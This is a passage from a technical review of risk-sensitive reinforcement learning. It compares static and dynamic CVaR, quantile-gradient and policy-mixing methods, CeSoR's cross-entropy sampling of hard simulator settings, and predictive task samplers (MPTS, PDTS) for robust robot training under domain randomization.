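Static CVaR has no such equation, and its best policy may need to depend on the rewards so far, because a gamble is harmless only once the return is safely above the threshold. A policy that receives only the physical state does not have the information to determine when the return has reached that level.

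Dynamic CVaR doesn't require memory, but it is hard to interpret. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that it can be too cautious or too optimistic. In one of the paper's examples, with the rewards scaled up and numbers filled in, a robot can accept a guaranteed return of 1 or attempt a task that returns 100. Each attempt has a 30% chance of failure. If the first attempt fails, the robot tries once more, and if both fail, the return is 0.

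Both attempts fail in 9% of episodes. At α = 0.2, the worst 20% of episodes therefore consists of these 9%, which return 0, and another 11% that succeed, giving a static CVaR of 55. The dynamic CVaR is 0. Failures fill the worst fifth of outcomes for the second attempt, so that attempt has a value of 0. The robot needs a second attempt in more than a fifth of episodes, so the whole task also has a value of 0. A robot maximising dynamic CVaR would therefore choose the certain return of 1.

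The opposite error occurs when a rare disaster follows a state that otherwise looks good. Suppose an action leads equally often to state A, where the return is always 40, and state B, where it is 0 one time in ten and 100 otherwise. At α = 0.2, state B has a CVaR of 50, so the worst fifth of first-step outcomes all lead to A, and the action's dynamic CVaR is 40. But 5% of episodes return 0, which lowers the static CVaR to 30. An alternative that always returns 35 is therefore better by the static measure but worse by the dynamic one.

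### A rule that maximises neither

The usual rule for distributional critics, which picks the action with the best CVaR in each state, maximises neither static nor dynamic CVaR. In the example with two attempts, the critic learns the full distribution of returns at the start. Attempting the task has a CVaR of 55 and the alternative has a CVaR of 1, so the rule picks the attempt, which is the best static choice. In a variant, the robot has to make the first attempt and, only if it fails, chooses between a second attempt and a certain return of 1. At that point the second attempt has a CVaR of 0, so the rule picks the certain return, as dynamic CVaR would. The whole episode then has a static CVaR of 1, whereas always trying again would have given 55.

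The rule fails because it treats the second decision as the start of a new episode. Judged that way, a 30% risk is too high for α = 0.2, but only 30% of episodes reach that decision. Lim and Malik use such examples to prove that the rule can miss both optima even when the best static policy needs no memory. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, likewise prove that existing distributional methods do not guarantee the best policy, or even an improvement.

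The error also appears in less contrived problems. Lim and Malik describe a task with three successive decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Because chance partly averages out over three rewards, the riskier choice is best throughout once α rises a little above 0.6. If the last decision is considered alone, the riskier choice is best only when α exceeds about 0.8, so the usual rule is too cautious when α is between these two values.

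They fix this by carrying a threshold $s$ through the episode. It starts at the estimated VaR, and after each reward $r$ it becomes $(s-r)/\gamma$, the return still needed to reach VaR. The program then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below this threshold. In the modified example, the threshold is still 100 after a failed first attempt. A second attempt falls short by 30 on average, while the certain return of 1 falls short by 99, so the robot tries again.

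If the best static policy is unique and needs no memory, this procedure reproduces it from a correct estimate of that policy's returns. Lim and Malik leave open whether learning always reaches that estimate. In their options-trading tests on the price histories of ten large companies, the procedure had a better CVaR than the usual rule. It also did better on the Atari game Asterix at α = 0.25, where the usual rule was worse than ordinary training even by CVaR.

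Results on control tasks have been less encouraging. Luo and colleagues tried both rules on Lunar Lander at α = 0.1, and neither learned a reasonable policy in two million steps. Both also generally did badly on three simulated robots at α = 0.2. On a much smaller task in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an established quantile critic found the best policy for α = 0.1 in all six runs. The critics can evidently represent a cautious policy, but finding one is harder in a large problem where bad outcomes are rare.

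### Raising the low quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026) use a quantile critic in a different way in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. They keep the CVaR policy gradient and add a second update that learns from all the data. CVaR is by definition the average of the quantiles up to level α, so they maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+\omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(R)\big],$$

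where β is drawn uniformly between 0 and α. Both terms are the same number, so the weight ω has no effect on which policy is best. It determines how much of the update comes from the worst trajectories and how much comes from the critic.

The second form is useful because a single quantile of the total return does have a Bellman equation. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, derived one that a program can solve from samples, without knowing the transition probabilities. With random rewards and a discount factor it reads

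$$q(s,\beta,a)=\mathrm{VaR}_\beta\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',u,a')\,\big],\qquad u\sim U[0,1].$$

The random level $u$ represents luck in the rest of the episode, since a quantile at a random level is a random draw of the return. The maximum allows a different action at each level. In the modified example, after a failed first attempt, the best action is to accept the 1 at levels up to 0.3 and to try again at higher levels. At the start of the episode, the best achievable quantile is therefore 1 at levels up to 0.09 and 100 at higher levels.

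A policy built directly from this equation has to know its current quantile level. Luo and Delage consider this hard to learn reliably with neural networks, so they train a Markovian policy, one that uses only the current state. The level matters only during training. Each trajectory starts at a random level between 0 and α, and after every reward the program looks up the level in the new state that corresponds to the return still needed:

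$$\beta_{t+1}=\min\Big\{\beta : v(s_{t+1},\beta)\ge\frac{v(s_t,\beta_t)-r_t}{\gamma}\Big\}.$$

Here $v(s,\beta)$ is the critic's estimate of the β-quantile of the return from state $s$. Suppose the program starts at level 0.2, where the estimate is 30, with no discounting. If the first reward is 25, the rest of the episode has to return only 5 to reach 30. If 2% of episodes from the new state return less than 5, the level falls to 0.02. If the first reward is 0 and the median return from the new state is 30, the level rises to 0.5.

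The policy update then needs an advantage, a measure of how good an action was compared with what the critic expected. With the plain quantile loss, it is

$$A(s,\beta,a)=\beta-\Pr\big[\,r+\gamma v(s',u)<v(s,\beta)\,\big].$$

An action has a positive advantage if less than a fraction β of its outcomes fall below the current β-quantile. A successful trajectory can therefore directly increase the probability of its actions, which never happens with the plain CVaR policy gradient.

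In theory, a flat tail can still stop the policy from improving. The puck-pushing robot does nothing in 75% of attempts, for a return of 20, and pushes gently in the rest, for a return of 60. If the critic's estimate at level 0.2 is exactly 20, both actions have the same advantage and the policy does not change. In practice, a learned estimate fluctuates. Whenever it is slightly above 20, doing nothing has an advantage of −0.8 and a gentle push has +0.2, so the policy should gradually shift towards pushing. This may help explain why the method works on a maze where the plain gradient vanishes, though Luo and Delage assume continuous returns and do not analyse this case.

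### What is proved about quantile gradients

The firmest results are for policies that take the quantile level as an input. Luo and Delage prove that each critic update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge to a single set. The proof requires a smoothed loss and excludes levels very close to 0 and 1. Without these changes, the true optimal quantiles are the only fixed point under mild conditions, but the updates are not proven to reach it. They also prove that sufficiently small policy updates never lower the critic's values when the policy is a softmax over finitely many actions and rewards are bounded.

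Much less is known about the Markovian version, which is the one they tested. If the best policy for a given quantile is unique and Markovian, tracking the level recovers it from its own quantiles. That policy also maximises the expected advantage if the critic already holds those quantiles. It is not known whether the updates converge to it from an arbitrary starting policy and critic. A Markovian policy may also not achieve the best static CVaR, for the reason given earlier. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites several proofs that such policies are not sufficient in general.

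The update also lacks a factor that appears in the gradient of the objective. For a single decision, averaging the advantage over actions gives an update of $-\nabla_\theta F(v)$, where $F$ is the distribution function of the return. The gradient of the quantile is $-\nabla_\theta F(v)/f(v)$, where $f$ is the density of the return, by the same moving-threshold argument that gave the CVaR gradient. The missing factor $1/f(v)$ does not change the update's direction for one quantile, but it does when the program averages over several. A quantile that a small policy change would raise by 50 points may get no more weight than one that would rise by 1. With the plain loss, the second term is therefore better understood as a helpful push to raise the low quantiles than as another estimate of the CVaR gradient.

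As a safeguard, Luo and Delage reduce ω to zero during training, after which the method is the plain CVaR policy gradient, with the same convergence guarantees. On Lunar Lander, they kept ω at 0.5 for the first 40% of training and then lowered it steadily. On the inverted pendulum, they switched it to zero after 25%. Used this way, the quantile term works much like EPOpt's warm-up, except that it already steers training towards cautious policies. On the maze, they kept ω at 0.5 throughout, so the guarantees do not cover that result.

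### Mixing a cautious policy with an ordinary one

Policy mixing, the 2024 method of Luo and colleagues, uses the better trajectories to train a second policy. The robot acts according to

$$\pi(a\mid s)=w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,\pi^{n}(a\mid s).$$

The risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ learns from every stored trajectory to maximize the average return. The CVaR policy gradient trains only the adjustable policy $\pi'$ and the weight $w(s)$, the probability of using $\pi'$ in state $s$.

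The guarded maze shows why this can work. An agent already on the long, safe path should walk to the target under either objective, so the two policies need to differ only near the start. After training, $w$ was high there and much lower along the rest of the route. The risk-neutral part also gets the agent to the target early in training, so the worst returns are no longer all equal and the CVaR gradient does not vanish.

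In the maze, Luo and colleagues supplied the best risk-neutral policy in advance, which made the task much easier than it was for the plain CVaR policy gradient. In the other tasks, the program learned the risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ during training. At α = 0.2, simulated half-cheetah and ant robots trained with the mixed policy learned to move away from a region with noisy rewards, while those trained with the plain gradient stayed near their starting point. Each update used only 15 trajectories, so the plain gradient could learn only from the three with the lowest returns.

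Mixing helps when the cautious and risk-neutral actions are the same in most states, which explains its uneven results on Lunar Lander. In the version by Luo and colleagues, landing on the right earns a random bonus with a mean of zero, so a risk-neutral policy has no reason to prefer either side. The mixed policy landed on the left more often than a policy trained in the ordinary way. It landed on the right only in the version by Mead and colleagues, where the two objectives favor different sides.

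An approach that follows the risk-neutral policy in a large set of states is probably a poor fit for uncertain physics, because a robot of unknown mass may need a slower gait or a lower stance at every step.

### The 2026 comparison

Luo and Delage compared quantile gradients with the plain CVaR policy gradient, the predicted weights of Kim and Min, return capping and policy mixing. They ran each method with ten random seeds and updated the policy after every 20 trajectories. In the maze, a random penalty or bonus with a standard deviation of 30 makes the short path risky. Lunar Lander again has a zero-mean bonus on the right, with a standard deviation of 100. In the third task, a cart must balance a pole, and each step to the right of a certain point adds noise to the reward.

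| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lunar Lander, α = 0.2 | Inverted pendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR policy gradient | learned no reasonable policy | learned more slowly than the best two | slow, but avoided the noisy region |
| Predicted weights | improved at first, then failed | learned no reasonable policy | high return, often in the noisy region |
| Return capping | high return, but long path only in some runs | high return, but did not reliably land left | high return, often in the noisy region |
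| Policy mixing | not included | slightly better than the plain gradient | faster than the plain gradient, slower than the rest |
| Quantile gradients | quickly settled on the long path | landed left almost every time, highest CVaR | high return and avoided the noisy region |

Quantile gradients were the only method to succeed on all three tasks, but the small batches favour any method that uses all its data. At α = 0.1, the plain gradient keeps two of 20 trajectories and gives the one at the threshold zero weight, so every update in the maze came from a single trajectory. Larger batches would not have fixed the flat tail in the maze, but they might have sped up learning on the other two tasks.

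The comparison may also understate how well return capping works. In the maze, Luo and Delage fixed the cap at the VaR of the best CVaR policy. Setting the minimum cap to this value had worked worst in Mead and colleagues' mazes. With a cap that started low and rose during training, the agent might have found the long path more reliably. Luo and Delage also removed the clipped updates that Mead and colleagues had used, to compare the methods on equal terms.

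The critic in these experiments had only ten quantile levels. At α = 0.2, two of them lie in the tail, at 0.05 and 0.15. At α = 0.1 only one does, so in the maze the quantile term used a single quantile rather than an average over the tail. One quantile was enough for this task, where the choice is between two paths. A robot with rare but very severe failures might need a critic with many more levels.

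Luo and Delage left out the half-cheetah and ant tasks, where policy mixing had produced its most striking results. They found that these robots could earn high returns while wandering near their starting point, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. They describe designing good tests for risk aversion as a separate research problem. In their three remaining tasks, the risk is in the rewards and the physics stays the same from one episode to the next.

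### Physics that the critic cannot observe

Randomized physics causes a problem for distributional critics that none of these tasks would reveal. A simulator setting stays fixed for a whole episode, but the critic's one-step targets can be computed as if the setting changed at every step.

Suppose that friction is equally likely to be good or bad throughout an episode, and that the robot's state looks the same in both cases. The robot earns 1 point per step for 100 steps with good friction and nothing with bad friction. The true return is therefore 0 or 100, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0. Because the states look the same, the critic adds each reward, whether 0 or 1, to the same predicted distribution of future returns. It learns the distribution of 100 independent coin tosses, which has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so it estimates a CVaR of about 43 instead of 0.

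Real robots are a less extreme case because their movements reveal something about the physics, but a single state rarely reveals everything. Methods that rank or cap the returns of complete trajectories avoid the problem because each return comes from one setting. Targets that span many steps reduce it. Luo and Delage use such targets, though their weights fade over roughly 20 steps.

A simulator also allows a more direct solution, giving the critic the dynamics parameters as inputs. The policy does not need them, and only the policy has to run on the real machine. The critic then learns a separate return distribution for each parameter setting. To measure risk across all settings, the program has to combine these distributions at the start of the episode, weighted by $P(\xi)$, before it takes the low quantiles.

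## Sampling the difficult simulator settings more often

In domain randomization, the engineer chooses the distribution of simulator settings $P(\xi)$, so a program can sample difficult settings, such as slippery tables and heavy torsos, more often than they occur under $P$ and quickly collect many bad outcomes.

### Correcting for the changed frequencies

Suppose that 5% of settings make the robot fail. A batch of 240 trajectories drawn from $P$ contains about 12 failures, and CVaR training at α = 0.05 learns from those 12 alone. If the program draws failing settings half the time, the batch contains 120 failures. But it now represents a world in which half of all machines fail. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each trajectory's contribution to the update by

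$$w(\xi)=\frac{P(\xi)}{Q(\xi)},$$

where $Q$ is the distribution that the program actually samples from. Trajectories from failing settings get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the others get 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The 120 failures then count as much as 12 ordinary trajectories and the 120 successes as much as 228, the same proportions as in a batch from $P$. For any quantity $h$ computed from a trajectory, $\mathbb{E}_Q[w\,h]=\mathbb{E}_P[h]$, so the objective does not change.

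The CVaR estimate now averages over 120 failures instead of 12, which cuts its variance to about a tenth if VaR is known. But this batch gives a noisier estimate of the average return than an ordinary one, because the successes carry most of the weight and there are only half as many of them. Its effective sample size, commonly computed as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about 133 trajectories instead of 240.

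Without the weights, the program optimises a different objective. A policy change that gains 10 points in the failing settings and loses 5 in all others lowers the true average return by 4.25 points but raises the unweighted average of this batch by 2.5. A method that keeps the worst 5% of the batch would keep 12 of the 120 failures, which correspond to the worst 0.5% of outcomes under $P$. The effective α would therefore be 0.005 instead of the 0.05 the engineer intended.

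Dropping the weights can also be deliberate. If the program drew only from the failing 5% of settings, in the same relative proportions as $P$, the unweighted average over its batch would estimate CVaR over settings at α = 0.05.

### How CeSoR finds the difficult settings

In this example, the engineer knew which settings cause failure. Usually nobody knows this in advance, and those settings change as the policy improves. CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk optimization), a 2022 method by Greenberg and colleagues, learns which settings are difficult during training.

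The engineer first chooses a family of sampling distributions $Q_\phi$, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean. Training starts with $Q_\phi=P$. After each batch, the cross-entropy method moves the parameters φ towards the settings that produced low returns:

$$\phi\leftarrow\arg\max_{\phi'}\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[R_i\le q]\,\log Q_{\phi'}(\xi_i).$$

This is a weighted maximum-likelihood fit to the settings of the bad trajectories. With enough data, it finds the distribution in the chosen family that is closest in KL divergence to the true distribution of settings in the tail. For a normal distribution, the fitted parameters are the weighted mean and variance of the bad trajectories' settings.

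Suppose torso mass has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the three worst trajectories in the first batch came from masses of 8.2, 8.6 and 9.0. If only the mean is adjustable, it moves to their average, 8.6. A torso of mass 8.6 is now sampled about 4.5 times as often as under $P$, so its trajectories get a weight of 0.22 in the next batch.

If the threshold $q$ were set to VaR from the start, then at α = 0.01 a batch of 400 trajectories from $P$ would have only about four in the tail, too few for a stable fit. CeSoR therefore fits to the worst 20% of the current batch until more than 20% of the batch lies in the true tail, and then sets $q$ to VaR. In a toy test that targeted the lowest tenth of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of the sampled numbers reached the target mean of 0.05 within two updates.

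A fifth of every batch still comes from $P$. Estimating VaR requires these reference trajectories, which also cover the whole range of settings in case different ones become difficult later. With 400 trajectories per batch, 80 come from $P$, so at α = 0.01 the VaR estimate is just the lowest of 80 returns. Sampling difficult settings more often makes the average over the tail less noisy, but it does not make the VaR estimate more accurate.

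CeSoR also keeps the weights between 0.2 and 5, because a setting that is rare under $Q$ could otherwise dominate an update. These limits bring back some bias. In the example with 5% failing settings, they would double the weight of each failure from 0.1 to 0.2.

### Lowering the risk level during training

More failures in the batch do not by themselves cure blindness to success. In the guarded maze, where a short path risks a costly encounter with a guard and a long path avoids it, the sampler alone failed just as the standard CVaR method did. CeSoR therefore also changes the risk level. At update $m$ of $M$, it uses

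$$\alpha_m=\max\Big(\alpha,\;1-(1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8M}\Big).$$

The CVaR level falls steadily from 1 to its target over the first 80% of training and then stays there. Because the objective is fixed in the final phase, the convergence guarantee of the plain CVaR policy gradient still applies, under the same assumptions of continuous returns and suitable step sizes.

The schedule can leave the policy at the risk-neutral optimum, as it did in the maze when Greenberg and colleagues used it without the sampler.

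The maze results suggest that timing is the problem. The short path returned 4 points on average and the long path 2. Since the guard costs 6.4 points on average, the short path returns about 10.4 when there is no guard. For risk levels of 0.2 and above, its CVaR is then roughly

$$10.4-\frac{6.4}{\alpha},$$

which falls below 2 once α is less than about 0.76. The schedule reaches this level after about 50 of the 250 updates. Until then, the objective favours the short path, and a policy that has settled on it no longer produces long-path episodes to learn from.

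The full method did learn the long path. Greenberg and colleagues credit the sampler, which they say preserves risk aversion while α is still high. With exact importance weights, the sampler could not do this at α = 1, because the expected weighted update is the same whichever settings the program samples.

The limits on the weights may explain the discrepancy. If the sampler raises the guard's probability from 20% to 90%, episodes without a guard should get a weight of 8, but the limit is 5. This raises the guard's average charge in the weighted batch, including reference episodes, from 6.4 to about 8.4 points, which cancels the short path's lead. The lower limit of 0.2 has a similar effect when the guard's charge is very high. The ablations switch the sampler and the schedule on and off but not the limits, so the limits' contribution is unknown. If that contribution is large, CeSoR could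 still get stuck on a task where the risk-neutral policy has a bigger lead.

### What CeSoR achieved

In the maze at α = 0.05, CeSoR had a CVaR of −7 and a mean return of 2. Ordinary training had a higher mean of 4 but a CVaR of −63. The standard CVaR method scored −32 on both measures because its agent never reached the target. A quantile critic trained for CVaR also scored −32 on both, so learning the whole return distribution did not solve this problem.

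The second test was a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes 20 random decisions, each with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes include one. The sampler controls the probabilities of the leader's actions and learned to make turns and emergency brakes more common. At α = 0.01, CeSoR lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its car kept a larger distance from the leader and avoided the rare collisions. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy and had a worse CVaR than ordinary training.

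The third test was the server-allocation task, where a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than that of ordinary training and 17% lower than that of the standard CVaR method. Its average cost was only 7% higher than that of ordinary training and 33% lower than that of the standard CVaR method. In both the driving and the server tasks, removing either the sampler or the schedule worsened both the mean and the CVaR.

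The server task also exposed a weakness of the sampler. It could make peaks more frequent, but its family of distributions could not make episodes with exactly one peak common without also producing episodes with several. When the sampler was fitted to the worst 30% of each batch instead of the worst 20%, it failed to move towards the tail at all. An engineer can detect this failure by comparing the average return of the sampler's trajectories with the CVaR of the reference trajectories, both of which the program already has. If the sampler works, the average should approach the CVaR.

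None of these tasks randomizes a robot's physics, and with varied physics some settings may stay difficult throughout training. In the maze task, by contrast, the guard no longer affects the agent's return once the agent avoids the guarded zone, and the sampler drifts back to the original distribution.

In 2023, Greenberg and colleagues applied the same sampler to robots with varied bodies in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt to each new setting from a little experience. To check whether the sampler has to keep adjusting, they compared it with a naive version that ran 100 settings at the start, picked the five worst, and used only those for the rest of training.

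On a half-cheetah whose body varied between settings, the average return in the worst 5% of settings was 935 with the adaptive sampler, 839 with the fixed list and 835 with ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. In three further tests, each with ten varied parameters, the fixed list did worse than ordinary training by 70, 196 and 10 points. The adaptive sampler did better than ordinary training by 101, 161 and 11 points, although the last difference is within the noise. The fixed list's two faults are that five settings cover very little of the range and that the hardest settings for an untrained policy may be easy for a trained one.

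### Predicting difficulty before simulating

CeSoR represents difficulty with a few distribution parameters. If the hopper fails with both very light and very heavy torsos, a single normal distribution cannot concentrate on both without also covering the easy masses between them. A neural network that predicts the outcome for each setting does not have this restriction.

Model Predictive Task Sampling (MPTS), which first appeared in 2025, uses such a network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation*, describe a loop that works as follows for domain randomization:

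1. Draw $\hat B$ candidate settings from $P(\xi)$, more than the program will simulate.
2. Predict the policy's loss, meaning its negative return, in each candidate.
3. Keep the $B$ candidates with the highest scores.
4. Simulate only those, update the policy on the results without importance weights, and train the network on the new pairs of settings and losses.

The score is $\gamma_0 m+\gamma_1 s$, where $m$ is the predicted loss and $s$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, so it favours settings that look difficult or whose loss is uncertain. An encoder compresses the latest batch of results into a random summary, and a decoder predicts the loss of any setting from that summary. Repeating this with different random draws gives a set of predictions, whose mean is $m$ and whose standard deviation is $s$. During its own training, the encoder is penalised for departing from its previous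 summary, so information from older batches carries over.

A method that trains on the worst half of settings normally has to simulate 40 settings to train on 20. MPTS simulates only the 20, and its network adds little computation. On Lunar Lander, the running time was about the same as for plain domain randomization. If the predictions were perfect and the uncertainty term were zero, the update would follow CVaR over settings at $\alpha=B/\hat B$. Because MPTS selects only by setting, successful trajectories from difficult settings stay in the update.

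The network learns from results under the old policy but predicts results under the new one. Wang and colleagues prove that the candidate settings' order of difficulty is likely to stay the same after an update if the policy's step is small enough compared with the smallest difference in loss between any two candidates. This condition is hard to meet with many candidates, because some pair will almost always be nearly tied. Near-ties matter little in practice unless they lie at the boundary between selected and rejected settings.

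The network predicted losses with moderate accuracy. On Ergo-Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the correlation between predicted and actual losses stayed around 0.4. On Lunar Lander it rose above 0.6 early in training and then settled near 0.3. These correlations cover only the selected settings, which presumably vary less than the full set of candidates, so the correlations may understate how well the network separates easy settings from difficult ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls during training because the selection converges and the network receives less varied settings.

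The Lunar Lander experiment randomized a single dynamics parameter, the strength of the main engine, between 4 and 20. MPTS drew weak engines more often but still covered the whole range early in training. Averaged over ten runs, its return in the worst tenth of settings was the highest of the methods compared, more than 20% above that of domain randomization. Its average return was as good as domain randomization's.

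### When the selection becomes too narrow

A larger pool of candidates brings the selection closer to the worst case, and the extra predictions take little compute. But Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast and Robust* that MPTS can collapse when the pool is eight times the batch size. In their test on a simulated two-legged walker that has to reach different target speeds, performance fell sharply, and a plot of the sampled speeds showed that the selection had concentrated on a narrow range.

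For example, suppose that weaker engines always make the lander's task harder and that the network predicts this correctly. With a pool eight times the batch size, the selected engine strengths lie roughly between 4 and 6. With a pool 64 times the batch size, they lie between 4 and 4.25, and the policy hardly ever trains with any other engine. More accurate predictions make this worse. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that if difficulty varies continuously and has a single peak, the probability that every selected setting is close to the peak approaches 1 as the pool grows.

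Their method, Posterior and Diversity Synergized Task Sampling (PDTS), scores whole batches instead of individual settings. It looks for the batch $T$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in T}\hat\ell_i+\gamma\,S(T),$$

where $\hat\ell_i$ is the predicted loss in setting $i$ and $S$ measures how far apart the settings are. Finding the best batch exactly is computationally hard, so the program uses an approximate search. Qu and colleagues give the sum of squared distances between settings as an example of $S$. With a single parameter, that particular measure rewards placing half the batch at each end of the range, so a large γ could leave the middle empty.

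PDTS also handles uncertainty more simply by using posterior sampling, which draws one random summary from the encoder and uses the resulting predictions for all candidates. Settings with uncertain predictions sometimes look difficult by chance and get simulated, so the engineer does not have to balance $\gamma_0$ against $\gamma_1$, but must still choose the weight γ of the diversity term.

With these changes, the pool could be 64 times the batch size. Qu and colleagues tested PDTS with seven random seeds on Lunar Lander, Ergo-Reacher and Pusher, another robot-arm task. In the worst tenth of settings, it beat domain randomization by more than 8% on every task and by 73% on Lunar Lander. It also matched domain randomization's best average return with 2.4 times fewer training steps on Pusher and 1.3 times fewer on Lunar Lander. Its advantage was smaller on Ergo-Reacher, which has more randomized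 parameters than the other two. This fits their diagnosis, since they expect the selection to concentrate more easily when there are few parameters.

Two further tests used camera images. One randomized the lighting for a gripper arm, and the other randomized the goal position for a four-legged robot. PDTS had the best success rate in the worst half of settings in both tests. Neither test varied the robot's physics, but prediction saves more computation in such tests because each simulated trajectory also requires rendering images.

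Qu and colleagues also compared PDTS with the cross-entropy sampler for meta-reinforcement learning, using the same underlying learner. On the half-cheetah with a varied body, the average return in the worst 5% of settings was 993 for PDTS, 945 for MPTS and 855 for the cross-entropy sampler. With varied mass, the figures were 1,296, 1,209 and 1,197. PDTS outperformed the cross-entropy sampler by about three standard errors in the first test but only 1.4 in the second.

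### Predictions that lag behind the policy

PDTS changes how the program selects settings but keeps the same prediction network, and with it the delay of one update. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, bound the average prediction error by

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{fit}}}+L\eta G.$$

The first term covers errors in fitting the old policy's losses from a small batch. The second is the most that one update can change the loss in a setting when the step size is $\eta$, gradients are no larger than $G$, and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the policy. More data shrinks only the first term. For example, after an update teaches the lander to handle weak engines, the network may still rank them as the most difficult because it was fitted to the old policy's losses.

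The October 2026 method trains the network to predict the batch of results under the next policy from the batch under the current one. These pairs are already in the training history, so the method needs no extra simulation. It reuses the last three pairs, with slightly less weight on older ones, which helps with the small batches. If the network captures the direction in which losses are moving, the part of the error caused by the delay shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$ instead of $\eta$. The proof assumes that the network does this, so the experiments have to test that assumption.

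Wen and colleagues ran all methods ten times on the two domain-randomization tasks. They report average returns over the worst tenth and the worst half of settings, with standard errors:

| Method | Lunar Lander, worst 10% | Lunar Lander, worst 50% | Ergo-Reacher, worst 10% | Ergo-Reacher, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 243.0 ± 14.2 | 70.1 ± 1.4 | 83.8 ± 0.7 |
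| CVaR with full evaluation | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 184.2 ± 25.0 | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 85.3 ± 0.4 |
| Memory of difficult settings | 215.7 ± 17.9 | 258.7 ± 6.4 | 72.6 ± 2.0 | 83.8 ± 0.7 |
| MPTS | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 268.5 ± 3.4 | 75.7 ± 1.1 | 84.7 ± 0.5 |
| One-step-ahead prediction | 265.8 ± 2.1 | 285.3 ± 2.6 | 78.3 ± 0.7 | 86.5 ± 0.4 |

The full-evaluation method simulates every candidate and trains on those with the worst actual results. One-step-ahead prediction beats MPTS in all four columns, by about three standard errors in the worst tenth on Lunar Lander and two on Ergo-Reacher. Domain randomization varied much more between runs on Lunar Lander than either predictive method did. Its large standard error is a reason for caution about percentage gains on this task, including the 73% reported for PDTS, which came from a separate set of runs.

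To get these results, the program drew 1.5 candidates for every setting it simulated and dropped only the third that looked easiest, which corresponds to α of about 0.67 in the convention used here. Even so, the largest gains were in the worst tenth. This suggests that a program can improve rare outcomes without training on them exclusively, at least when one or a few parameters control the difficulty.

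In an ablation on Lunar Lander, a simpler network without the full version's attention mechanism still beat MPTS when it predicted one step ahead. MPTS with the same three-batch history remained worse than either one-step-ahead version. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting the next policy's losses rather than from the network's design or the reuse of data. The new predictor, with or without an added diversity term, also beat PDTS.

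In a related test on the two-legged walker, training took only 8% longer than with random sampling, while evaluating every candidate made it take 34% longer. A full training run on the domain-randomization tasks took about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 4.2 hours when every candidate was evaluated.

Wen and colleagues expect their one-step-ahead method to be less reliable after abrupt policy updates, with very noisy rewards, or in parts of the range that recent batches hardly covered. Poor coverage can perpetuate itself, because if the network wrongly rates a setting as easy, the program does not simulate it and gets no result that would correct the mistake. CeSoR's reference trajectories, the uncertainty term in MPTS and the random draws in PDTS all guard against this. The standard version of the one-step-ahead method selects by predicted loss alone, so its main protection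 is that it keeps two thirds of the candidates.

Difficulty is also easier to predict in these tests than it might be for a full robot. Lunar Lander randomizes only engine strength, and difficulty probably changes smoothly with it. Qu and colleagues note that their approach depends on such smoothness. A legged robot may suddenly start to fall when a particular combination of delay and friction makes its gait unstable, and a network trained on 20 settings per update could easily miss that region.

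### Settings that no policy can solve

On Lunar Lander, training on the settings with the worst actual results did far worse than domain randomization. Wang and colleagues saw the same failure in their own runs and attribute it to frequently sampling unsolvable settings. If an engine is too weak to slow the descent, the lander crashes whatever the policy does. Trajectories from that setting contain little useful information and replace ones the policy could learn from.

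Settings in which every policy does equally badly are a problem for the objective itself, and sampling them more often wastes more samples. Suppose that 5% of settings always return the same low score. At α = 0.05, CVaR over settings is then the same for every policy, so no method of estimating it can help. At α = 0.1, these settings make up half of the tail. Importance weights do not remove them, because the weights restore the frequencies in $P$, which includes these settings.

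The uncertainty term in MPTS offers partial protection. After many crashes with the same engine, the network's uncertainty about the outcome becomes low and the setting loses its bonus. But the setting's predicted loss stays high, so it keeps a high score unless $\gamma_1$ is large. A diversity term limits how many such settings enter one batch but does not exclude them.

The later results suggest that most of the lander's difficult settings were solvable. One-step-ahead prediction reached an average return of 266 in the worst tenth, close to its average of 285 over the worst half, which would be impossible if many of those engines made a crash unavoidable. The weak engines were probably too difficult for a policy that had not yet learned to land with a normal one. For such settings, it is better to sample broadly at first and concentrate on the tail later than to remove them.

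An engineer can test a suspicious setting by training a separate policy in that setting alone. If this policy learns the task, the setting should stay in $P$. If it also fails, the setting probably adds nothing to training, and the engineer can leave it out. But if the real machine's engine might be that weak, leaving the setting out does not make the machine safe, and it needs a stronger engine.

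## Uncertainty sets, adversaries and soft weights

Leaving a setting out of training amounts to deciding which machines the policy has to handle. Robust control starts from that decision. The engineer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of transition models, and looks for the policy whose return is highest under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,p).$$

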